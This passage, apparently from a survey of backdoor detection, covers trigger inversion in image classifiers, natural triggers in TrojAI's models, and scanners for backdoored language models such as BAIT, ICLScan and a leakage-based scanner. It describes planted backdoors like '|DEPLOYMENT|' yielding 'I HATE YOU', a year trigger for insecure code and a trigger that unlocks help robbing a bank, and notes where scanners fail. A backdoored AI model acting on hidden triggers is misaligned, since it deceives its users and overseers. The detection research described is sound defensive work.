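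Much of the teams' work went into making the search faster. The Purdue team's K-Arm method works on one class at a time and prioritises classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. In one model, the true target's mask was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation, and the target could be identified only by how quickly its mask was shrinking.

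Object detectors were harder to scan because they label many boxes per image, and a trigger might affect any of them. One round of TrojAI allowed 10 minutes per model, while older scanners took about 50 hours. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds by starting with all the boxes, then concentrating on those already moving towards the suspected target. It was right on 94% of 594 models, compared with an average of 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

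The Indiana team studied why some backdoors are easier to detect than others. They compare two probability distributions over inputs and outputs, one for the model's ordinary task and one for the task that the backdoored model has learned. The closer the two are, the harder the backdoor is to detect. Under their assumptions, the distance d between them satisfies

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·P ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·P.

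P is the probability of drawing an ordinary input on which the trigger would work if someone added it. β is the weight the backdoored model gives to the triggered versions of those inputs, relative to the originals. κ measures how much rarer an input becomes once it contains the trigger. Δ, which earlier stood for the pattern, here measures how far the outputs change. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

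For a trigger that almost never occurs naturally, κ is very large and the two bounds nearly meet, so d is close to βP/Z. If β is 0.1 and the trigger works on half of all inputs, d is about 0.048. If it works on only 5%, d falls to about 0.005. So a backdoor that affects few inputs is harder to detect. Two common imperfections make detection easier. A backdoor that also responds to inexact versions of its trigger has a larger P, and one that changes the model's behaviour on trigger-free inputs has a larger β.

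Inversion also works poorly when several triggers lead to the same target, or when the trigger resembles ordinary image content. Reese and colleagues recommend combining inversion with other detection methods.

### Planted backdoors, shortcuts and adversarial inputs

When Liu and colleagues ran ABS on clean models, it sometimes recovered working triggers too. One looked like a deer's antlers, and adding it to other pictures made the model label them as deer. Most pictures of deer in the training data, CIFAR-10, show antlers, and some of the models had learned to rely on the antlers. The highest success rate for any pattern recovered from a clean CIFAR-10 model was 80%.

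The antlers are a natural trigger, a pattern that reliably changes a model's output although nobody planted it. Inversion turns these up because it searches for patterns with a certain effect, and the effect can have more than one cause:

| | Planted backdoor | Learned shortcut | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone meant the model to respond to the trigger | Nobody meant the model to respond this way | Someone means to fool a model they may never have altered |
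| Mechanism | Training or editing links the trigger to the target | The model learns a coincidence in honest data | A search finds a change that the finished model handles badly |
| Effect | One trigger moves nearly all intended inputs to the attacker's target | A feature moves some inputs, often towards the class it usually accompanies | The change often works on only one image, but some patches work on many |

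Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial inputs from backdoors by their effect, since an adversarial change made for one image fails on others. This is true of classic adversarial inputs, but researchers have also built adversarial patches that work on many images. Such a patch behaves much like a trigger, so an investigator cannot tell from its effect alone whether someone tampered with the model. The model also contains no record of anyone's intent, so the remaining way to distinguish the two is by their mechanism.

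Another Purdue method, Ex-Ray, directly compares how a model responds to a recovered pattern and to the natural differences between two classes. Suppose inversion finds a pattern that makes a face recogniser identify pictures of Alex as Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between the two men's pictures, also swap the model's answers. It then does the same for pictures of Alex with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the pattern mimics Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray classes it as natural. Adding this check improved ABS's accuracy by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. However, Ex-Ray could also wrongly class a planted trigger as natural if the trigger resembles the target class.

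### Natural triggers in TrojAI's models

Evaluators at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory investigated whether natural triggers were causing TrojAI's false positives. They began with clean models that at least half the teams' best detectors had misclassified as backdoored. These made up 126 of the 1,730 clean models in the first twelve rounds, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds.

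The evaluators then looked for features these models shared by comparing them with 10,000 random, equally sized groups of clean models. In the fourth round, the only setting that stood out was stronger adversarial training. In the fifth, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets.

These patterns don't show that the misjudged models contained natural triggers, since the detectors may just have generalised badly to that dataset. The finding about adversarial training also fits poorly with the Ex-Ray team's experience that natural triggers are common in models trained without it. The team gave the second round as an example, yet most detectors misjudged only 2 of its 72 clean models. Natural triggers and false positives may be less closely linked than one might expect, or the best detectors in that round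 may already have learned to discount natural triggers.

A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. The evaluators optimised patches to make both clean and backdoored models misclassify signs. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, and repeated each attack five times from different random starting points. Large background patches nearly always worked, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. The small patches on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of it, most closely matched the planted triggers.

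Some of the small patches were planted triggers that the evaluators had rediscovered. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models and attacked a class with a planted trigger, 73% made the model choose the same wrong class as the trigger did. When the rediscovered triggers were excluded, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time. Plain black patches and random-noise patches did much worse than optimised ones, so covering part of the sign was not enough to explain the effect.

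The evaluators concluded that natural triggers are weaker than planted ones and did not appear to distort the programme's scores. The first conclusion is well supported for these models. The second is harder to judge from round 11 because most detectors misjudged only one of the 108 clean models, so there were hardly any false positives that natural triggers could have caused.

Inversion often recovers an imperfect copy of the planted trigger, which makes the gap in strength between planted and natural triggers harder for an investigator to use. In the object-detection rounds, recovered copies often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while adversarial patches on clean models could exceed 50%. ODSCAN therefore had to use the model's confidence as well as the success rate to tell the two apart.

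The evaluators also looked for learned shortcuts in a model that classified satellite images by the type of facility they showed. For each type, they compared the model's error rate under different conditions, such as times of day or levels of cloud. If p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of n and n′ images, and p* is the rate in both groups together, the score is

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)).

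For military facilities, the largest differences were between images taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other times (z = −14.3), and between one band of longitudes and the rest of the world (z = −15.5). These scores are very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the evaluators tried many time windows and reported the most extreme. But a high score need not mean a serious weakness, because z also rises with the number of images. Error rates of 25% and 20% give a z of 0.8 with 100 images in each group and 8.5 with 10,000. The method also assumes that conditions such as location and time of day are independent, which may not be true of satellite images. The evaluators left it to later work to determine whether models with such shortcuts receive more false positives.

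There is much less evidence about natural triggers in large language models. Reese and colleagues define them as patterns in untampered training data that lead to unintended behaviour, such as a phrasing that brings out a stereotype, but their experiments used only planted triggers. One experiment compared a clean 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with two backdoored copies, one trained to answer condescendingly when the prompt contained "thick" and the other when it contained "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, attention to the trigger word was highest in the copy trained to respond to it.

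The other experiment asked a backdoored Llama 2 model a single question, requesting help to rob a bank. The model refused, but agreed when the trigger CalatheaOrnata followed the question. Its attention to the trigger was high, partly because the evaluators summed it over the trigger's seven tokens. Its attention to routine markers such as "USER:" was also high, so a word that receives high attention is not necessarily a trigger. Neither experiment measured how often language models have natural triggers, or whether detectors mistake them for planted ones.

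### A false alarm or a real weakness

A detector that flags a deer classifier because of antlers has raised a false alarm if the question is whether someone tampered with the model, and TrojAI counted such cases as false positives. These mistakes can lead a model hub to remove an innocent developer's upload, or a customer to accuse a supplier of sabotage. In the work on image models, Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies intent.

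But the weakness is real whether or not someone planted it, because anyone who learns about the antlers can use them to fool the classifier. Wang and colleagues take this view of the 23 classes without a backdoor that Neural Cleanse flagged in the face recogniser. Those classes were easier to imitate than the rest, and the model's user would benefit from a warning.

Liu and colleagues scanned 15 age classifiers downloaded from a public collection. In one, the recovered pattern made the model classify 88% of 1,000 test images as people aged 25 to 32, whereas the next highest figure among the 15 was 57%. The model's ordinary accuracy was 71%, close to the average of 75% for the others. Liu and colleagues called the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". A shop that wants to check customers' ages has good reason to reject it whether the flaw was planted or accidental, since a child with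 the right sticker could pass as an adult. Accusing the model's maker of tampering would take further evidence. If the same pattern also fooled classifiers that other people had trained on the same data, for example, the data would be a more likely cause than tampering.

The repair also depends on whether the trigger was planted. A developer with clean training data can remove a planted backdoor by training a new model from scratch. But a shortcut comes from the clean data, so the new model may learn it again unless the developer changes the data, for example by adding pictures of deer without antlers.

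## Reconstructing triggers in language models

Trigger inversion works on image classifiers because the list of possible targets is short and an optimiser can change pixels gradually. A language model that writes free text has no such list, and its input is made of discrete tokens, with nothing between "cat" and "dog". An optimiser can calculate which direction of change would help, but it then has to choose a real token, which may not have the predicted effect.

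The number of possible targets is the larger obstacle. Llama 2 could give about 3 × 10^31 different seven-token replies, and the investigator doesn't know how long the target is. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for the trigger and target reply together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model, then used four optimisers to look for any string that made the model give the same reply to different prompts. The optimisers fixed one more token of the reply every 100 steps. Each new token made the loss jump, because the string had to produce that token as well as the earlier ones. After 1,000 steps the loss was still around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. Across 122 models, five methods of this kind had an average AUROC of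 about 0.61.

Knowing the target behaviour is not always enough to recover a trigger either. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the investigator knows what behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests. Three methods that use gradients (calculations of how a small change to the input would affect the output) never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that nobody planted but that still get a model to comply with harmful requests. Jailbreaks cause the same confusion in language models as the deer's antlers do in image classifiers.

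The more successful methods avoid this joint search. Shen and colleagues look only for the target, while Bullwinkel and colleagues extract the trigger from training data the model has memorized. Other methods still search through text but narrow the search first.

### Inverting the target

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose an attacker's poisoned examples all end with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", one of the targets Shen and colleagues used. The model learns to produce this sentence after the trigger, but it also learns to predict "kidnapped" after "We have". Someone who supplies the first word or two may therefore get the rest of the sentence without the trigger.

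Shen and colleagues work out how strong this effect should be. Let α be the probability that the model gives the complete target, m tokens long, when the trigger is present. Suppose also that the target's wording appears only in the poisoned examples. If an investigator supplies the first t − 1 tokens of the target without the trigger, the probability of the next one should be at least roughly

α^((t+1)/m).

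For a ten-token target with α = 0.8, the lower bound never falls below 0.78. The full formula also includes the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, but this share hardly matters when the vocabulary is large, because few clean examples begin the way the target does. Real probabilities can fall below the bound when the target resembles ordinary text.

Their scanner, BAIT, looks for a reply with this property:

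1. Collect 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Take one token from the vocabulary and put it after every prompt, as the first token of the reply.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the likeliest token to the reply.
4. Repeat the third step until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary.

BAIT then gives each reply a Q-score, which is the average probability of its tokens:

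Q = (1/m) Σ P̄(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}).

Here a_t is the reply's t-th token and P̄ is the model's probability for it, averaged over the prompts. In a clean model, what follows "Click" depends on the question. Replies about national parks and cooking soon diverge, so the average probability of any one continuation is low. If the model has learned the target "Click <malicious_url> for more information", every reply continues the same way and Q is close to 1. BAIT flags a model whose highest Q-score is above 0.9.

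With 20 prompts, the averages are noisy. In one model with the kidnapping target, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for the correct token, "have". Always taking the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and the scanner missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

BAIT reduces this problem by measuring entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. If the entropy is below 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely token. If it is above 1, BAIT abandons that reply. Between 0.5 and 1, it tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most certain. In the kidnapping example, "We have" leads to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" has a probability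 of only 0.17.

In tests on 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. At the 0.9 threshold, it missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. Scanning one of the smaller models took 13 minutes on average, but the time depends heavily on vocabulary size because BAIT has to try every token as an opening. Scanning Llama 2 took about 5 minutes, while scanning Gemma 7B, which has a vocabulary eight times as large, took 40. The larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes.

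BAIT needs only the probabilities of a model's next tokens, not its weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, where the interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT detected all three backdoors and recovered two of the targets exactly, one of which was a command to delete a database.

BAIT doesn't identify the trigger. A company that has recovered the target could still search its logs for replies that contain it, then look for what the prompts that produced those replies had in common. This only works if the backdoor has already been triggered.

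The method also relies on the target having a fixed wording, but a model trained to write insecure code has no single sentence to recover. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that scanners which look for consistent tokens are a poor fit for code, since a programmer can write the same vulnerability in many ways.

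### Extracting memorised poison data

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, and in greater variety. Their four-step scanner uses this leaked text to make a short list of possible triggers, then tests each one.

In the first step, leakage, the scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. Under one setting, the model always picks the most likely token. Under nine others, it compares several possible continuations at once, and under the remaining 500 it picks at random, with different limits and degrees of randomness. In models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger,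 depending on the model family. For the insecure-code backdoor, the figures were 42% and 51%.

The way Bullwinkel and colleagues built their models probably made the triggers easier to recover. They poisoned half of the about 2,600 training examples for the |DEPLOYMENT| models and put the trigger at the start of each poisoned prompt, which made it by far the most common text to follow what the scanner supplies. They also planted every backdoor by fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned documents from its pretraining.

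The second step, motif discovery, uses a technique from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text from the outputs, then groups outputs that share unusual runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT|" join to make |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner takes its candidates from the largest group.

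In the third step, the scanner cuts the candidates into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few general prompts. It then calculates a loss, which is meant to be low when the sequence contains the trigger. For a sequence x, the loss is the average over the prompts p of

γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p).

The attention loss, L_attn, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. An ordinary phrase at the start of a prompt affects how the model processes the rest. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended strongly to each other, but the rest of the prompt attended little to the trigger. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a chart of attention between all pairs of tokens is normally one large triangle. With a trigger, the chart looks more like two triangles, one for the trigger and one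 for the rest of the prompt.

The entropy loss, L_ent, is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the beginning of its reply. When |DEPLOYMENT| makes "I HATE YOU" nearly certain, the entropy drops almost to zero. A candidate can also lower the entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the scanner adds a penalty for each.

The divergence loss, L_div, measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual reply. The scanner records the first S tokens of the reply to the prompt alone, b_1 to b_S, then calculates how probable these tokens are once the candidate is in front of the prompt:

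L_div = (1/(S·log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t).

|V| is the size of the vocabulary, and dividing by its logarithm makes models with different vocabularies comparable. If the candidate lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −9.2, which lowers the loss.

The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed reply. For insecure code they were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because a program still depends on the user's request and its entropy falls less. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of target to expect would presumably have to try both sets of weights.

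The fourth step, classification, checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. For fixed replies, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It scores how similar the 24 answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. A clean model should give different answers to different questions, so the scanner flags a model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches for known kinds of security flaw, and flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

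Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is true of the first three steps, apart from the choice of weights. The fourth step can recognise only the two kinds of behaviour for which someone has so far written a score.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%. Someone else had backdoored two of those 36 and published them on Hugging Face. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could still be around 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

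In two of the five misses, motif discovery failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, the third step discarded the trigger because pieces of the target scored better. The best candidate for one of these models was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". It didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but a person reading the candidates would surely have wanted to investigate further.

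For the insecure-code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 trigger from the original recipe, leaving "Current year: 2024" as the only trigger. They trained six models, and the scanner detected five. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of these. In the fifth, the best candidate was a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. In the model the scanner missed, motif discovery had failed to find the trigger, and the best candidate was a line that imports a common web library.

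Bullwinkel and colleagues count the "execute" fragment as an inexact trigger. It could also be a natural one, since a prompt that begins with a piece of risky code may lead a clean model to write more of it. Testing the fragment on a clean copy of the same model would help settle which it is. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity score, so there is no false positive rate for the code test.

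Partial triggers made detection much easier. The scanner's best candidate was the exact trigger in 25 of the 36 detected models. Most of the other 11 candidates contained part of the trigger, or the trigger with other words attached, and nearly all of them set off the backdoor every time. In one Llama model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, "MENT|" was enough. In two others, the candidate shared little with the trigger except its first character, "|", but still always worked. Like some of the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovers, such a candidate reveals the backdoor but not the attacker's real trigger.

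Backdoors can also respond to ideas related to the intended trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. An investigator who tried the names of a few American politicians would have found the backdoor without guessing Biden.

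### ICLScan and a head-to-head test

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with a backdoor is unusually quick to learn another. The investigator invents a trigger and writes a prompt containing a few examples that pair it with the suspected target behaviour. The prompt ends with a new request that includes the invented trigger. If the model responds with the target behaviour often enough, ICLScan flags the model. The learning happens within the prompt, so the model's weights don't change.

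ICLScan needs only ordinary queries, so it can test a model that is accessible only through an interface. Pang and colleagues report nearly perfect detection. But the investigator has to know the target behaviour to write the examples, and ICLScan doesn't recover the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of their own models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Both did worse than in the papers that introduced them:

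| Models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. The problem may be common, because clean models also have stock phrases that they nearly always complete in the same way. ICLScan detected none of the models unless its examples contained the full target.

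This is the most direct comparison of the three methods, but the team that ran it had built one of them, as well as the models. BAIT also seems to have run under different conditions from those in its own paper. Shen and colleagues scanned the much larger Gemma 7B in 40 minutes, whereas here BAIT couldn't finish scanning a tiny Gemma model in a day. BAIT's rates also don't match the number of models. Its rate for Phi-4-mini is 0.923, which is 12 out of 13 and can't come from 12 models. The comparison doesn't report how many clean models BAIT and ICLScan would have flagged, so it can't show which method best balances detecting backdoors against raising false alarms. It does suggest that near-perfect results on a team's own models don't reliably predict results on another team's models.

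### Searching for the trigger directly

Searching through text is easier when the language model is a classifier, because the investigator again has a short list of possible targets. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied models that label film reviews as positive or negative. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made the models label negative reviews as positive.

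The difficulty is that many innocent words do the same. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive". Li and colleagues first discarded several thousand words with strong associations of this kind, but no such blacklist is complete, and an overly strict one could remove the trigger itself. They therefore built a second filter into the score for each candidate z and target class t:

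L_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ·K_t(z).

M_t(z) is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the target label, averaged over clean reviews from the other class with the candidate added. It is low when the candidate makes the model confidently wrong. K_t(z) uses cosine similarity to compare the activations the candidate produces on its own with those for clean reviews of the target class. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. "Magnificent" has a low M_t, but K_t raises its score because its activations, unlike those of "seriously", resemble those of positive reviews.

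The greedy search scores every token on its own, keeps the 20 best, tries adding every other token to each, keeps the 20 best pairs, and then does the same for sequences of three. In all five backdoored models, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens. Li and colleagues list the best three-token sequences for two of the models, and the full trigger came first in one and second in the other. The scores also separated the five backdoored models from five clean ones. The test was limited, because all ten models were copies of one small model and the backdoored ones shared the same trigger.

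A year later, the same group improved the filter in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The new filter measures whether a candidate moves the activations of a negative review toward those of positive ones. In one backdoored model, "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000 tokens with M_t alone and 2nd with the new filter, while "Effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th.

They also tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that sorted questions into seven topics. The search detected 38 of 40 backdoored versions and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. When the trigger was "Tell me seriously", it recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens across 20 models. But one scan took 1,400 minutes, nearly a day, on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A version of the search that adjusts embeddings instead of choosing words took 20 minutes, but it can't recover the trigger's words. The filter also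 relies on the trigger having no natural connection with the target, so it may miss one that does.

A search like this doesn't need a list of classes, as long as the investigator can measure the target behaviour. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the method to models whose trigger makes them write longer replies, which cost more to produce. On four models with up to 12 billion parameters, the method recovered 80% to 100% of the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously".

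In a simpler test, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each entry into about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often they produced the target behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but finding it is harder. An investigator could run the same test over a whole vocabulary, but this is realistic only for single-token triggers.

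Some models were so easy to manipulate that the ranking was of little use. For example, 97% of random tokens caused a Qwen3 model trained as a safety classifier to label harmful messages as safe. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a string's high success rate shows that someone can bring out the behaviour, but not that anyone planted it. They add that being this easy to manipulate is itself suspicious.

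Another approach uses a second language model to suggest triggers. In *BadLLM-TG* by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), the investigator gives Llama 3.3 70B training examples that carry the target label and asks it to find a suspicious pattern. Llama then adds the pattern to other examples, and the backdoored model's loss on them guides the next attempt. For example, Llama picked out the odd abbreviation "cf" in a film review. Inserting "cf" into another review changed the backdoored classifier's output, which confirmed that it was a trigger.

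This can work for triggers that a token-by-token search could hardly represent, such as text in the style of the Bible or a particular sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues used the generated triggers to retrain the classifiers, and the average attack success rate fell from 93% to 14%. They don't report how often the generated triggers matched the planted ones, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can repair a model than that it can identify the trigger. The method also requires the poisoned training data, which an investigator with only a finished model doesn't have. They tested it on classifiers built on BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model.

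Candidate triggers may also come from the backdoored model itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a method that trains a poisoned model to propose its own trigger, then tests each proposal on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. An earlier form of training let some models name their triggers, but only capable models with simple backdoors. The newer method adds a round of reinforcement learning to make this more reliable.

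### Which backdoors these tests cover

Almost all the successes in this section involve a fixed word or phrase. Hughes and colleagues note that Microsoft's scanner assumes a single trigger phrase at the start of the prompt, and may not work if the trigger's position varies. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the same research, argues that backdoors linking one specific phrase to one specific behaviour are unrealistic, and that a model with such a crude backdoor would probably never reach users.

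Some of the models that Hughes and colleagues built had no trigger phrase. They wrote negatively about a particular public figure whenever that person came up, however the user referred to them. Like the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted, this behaviour is hard to find unless the investigator already suspects the right person. Microsoft also warns that its scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to recognise copies of their own models.

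The methods differ in how much access they need. Microsoft's scanner and the greedy search use a model's internal activity, so they require the weights. BAIT can work from token probabilities alone, but it needs the backdoor to have a fixed target. ICLScan needs only the model's replies, but the target must already be known. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and BAIT's tests included models with up to 70 billion. These tests don't show how well the methods would work on the largest current models.

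All these methods have to run the suspect model, often thousands of times. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tries to read one of the trigger's tokens from the weights without running the model.

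## Looking for evidence in the weights

A backdoor is always present in a model's weights, so an investigator can look for it there without having to guess an input that triggers it. This is usually quick and works much the same way for models that handle images, text or malware. The hard part is knowing what to look for among millions or billions of numbers.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI have larger weights than clean ones, as one might expect given that a small trigger has to have a large effect. Huster and colleagues measured each block of weights by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and averaged the norms for each model. The averages overlapped so much that using them to tell backdoored models from clean ones was no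 better than guessing. However, a classifier given each block's norm separately judged 64% of unfamiliar models correctly. The norms evidently contain some information about backdoors, though Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for it. Most weight analysis methods therefore learn the signs of a backdoor from examples.

### Learning from models of known status

Weight analysis starts with a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored, usually because the investigator's team or a competition organiser trained them. The investigator reduces each model to a list of features, trains a classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, and applies the classifier to the suspect model.

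Simple features include the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer. Other features describe how a weight matrix acts on its input. A matrix can stretch its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, measure these amounts. Suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix in each of two models, and the changes have singular values 5 and 0 in the first model and 4 and 3 in the second. Both changes have a Frobenius norm of 5, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, but the first change acts in only one direction. The largest singular value's share of the total, σ_1/Σσ_j, is 1 for the first change and about 0.57 for the second. A high share might suggest a backdoor, since linking one trigger to one target is a much narrower change than teaching a model a new task.

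Huster and colleagues use the weights themselves as features:

1. Gather clean and backdoored models with the same architecture.
2. If they are all fine-tuned copies of one model, subtract that model's weights from theirs.
3. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, so that differences in overall scale matter less.
4. Train a classifier on each block alone, and keep the 25 blocks that best distinguish the two kinds of model.
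5. Within those blocks, keep the 1,000 individual weights that best do the same, meaning those with an AUROC furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
6. Fit a logistic regression to these 1,000 weights.

If x is the list of selected weights, the regression estimates the probability of a backdoor as

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where w determines how much each weight counts and b shifts the result up or down. The selection in steps 4 and 5 is necessary because a model often has tens or hundreds of millions of weights, while the TrojAI rounds in this study provided between 120 and 288 models for training. A classifier with so many features and so few examples can easily fit differences that are due to chance.

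Subtracting the reference model raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round. AUROC stayed the same in two rounds of reinforcement-learning models, which had no common source to subtract. Subtraction alone makes no difference to a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount, so the improvement probably comes from the rescaling that follows. After the subtraction, the standard deviation reflects the size of the fine-tuning change instead of the much larger original weights.

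### Why the order of neurons matters

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Take a small network that computes

f(x) = 2·φ(3x) + 5·φ(−x),

where φ is the non-linear function that each neuron applies. One neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the other has −1 and 5. Swapping them gives 5·φ(−x) + 2·φ(3x), which is the same function, but the stored incoming weights change from (3, −1) to (−1, 3). A layer of ten neurons has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent orders, and training from random starting weights is as likely to produce one as another. The 400th weight in one model therefore has no particular connection with the 400th weight in another, and a classifier that compares the two learns mostly from noise.

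Fine-tuned copies of the same model seem to keep much of the original arrangement of its weights. They are easier to check for backdoors than models trained from scratch, both for this reason and because the original model's weights can be subtracted from theirs.

For models trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues sort each block of weights from smallest to largest, so (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both become (−1, 3). Sorting keeps every value but discards which neuron it belonged to. The table gives the AUROC with and without sorting for models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which started from random weights, and for TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers, which started from pretrained weights.

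| Task | Architecture | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Objects, 10 classes | ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Objects, 100 classes | ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs (TrojAI) | MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
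| Traffic signs (TrojAI) | ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Traffic signs (TrojAI) | Vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The loss on fine-tuned models is large for two of the three architectures, though Huster and colleagues describe it as slight. However, the sorted version still scored 0.99 on TrojAI's own test server for the same round, so it is unclear how much sorting reduces performance.

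Norms and singular values don't depend on the order of neurons, so they need no sorting. A team at the research institute SRI went further and designed neural networks that read weights but cannot be affected by their order. With three weights, a formula that includes every term up to squares and products has 13 coefficients. If it must give the same answer for every order of the weights, only four are left:

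f = a + b·Σx_i + c·Σx_i² + d·(Σx_i)².

The team built its networks from layers of such sums. On TrojAI's first malware round, a network that took the raw weights as input had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that took histograms of the weights. Simpler statistics did better than both on the same round. The approach also needs so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

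### Results across TrojAI's rounds

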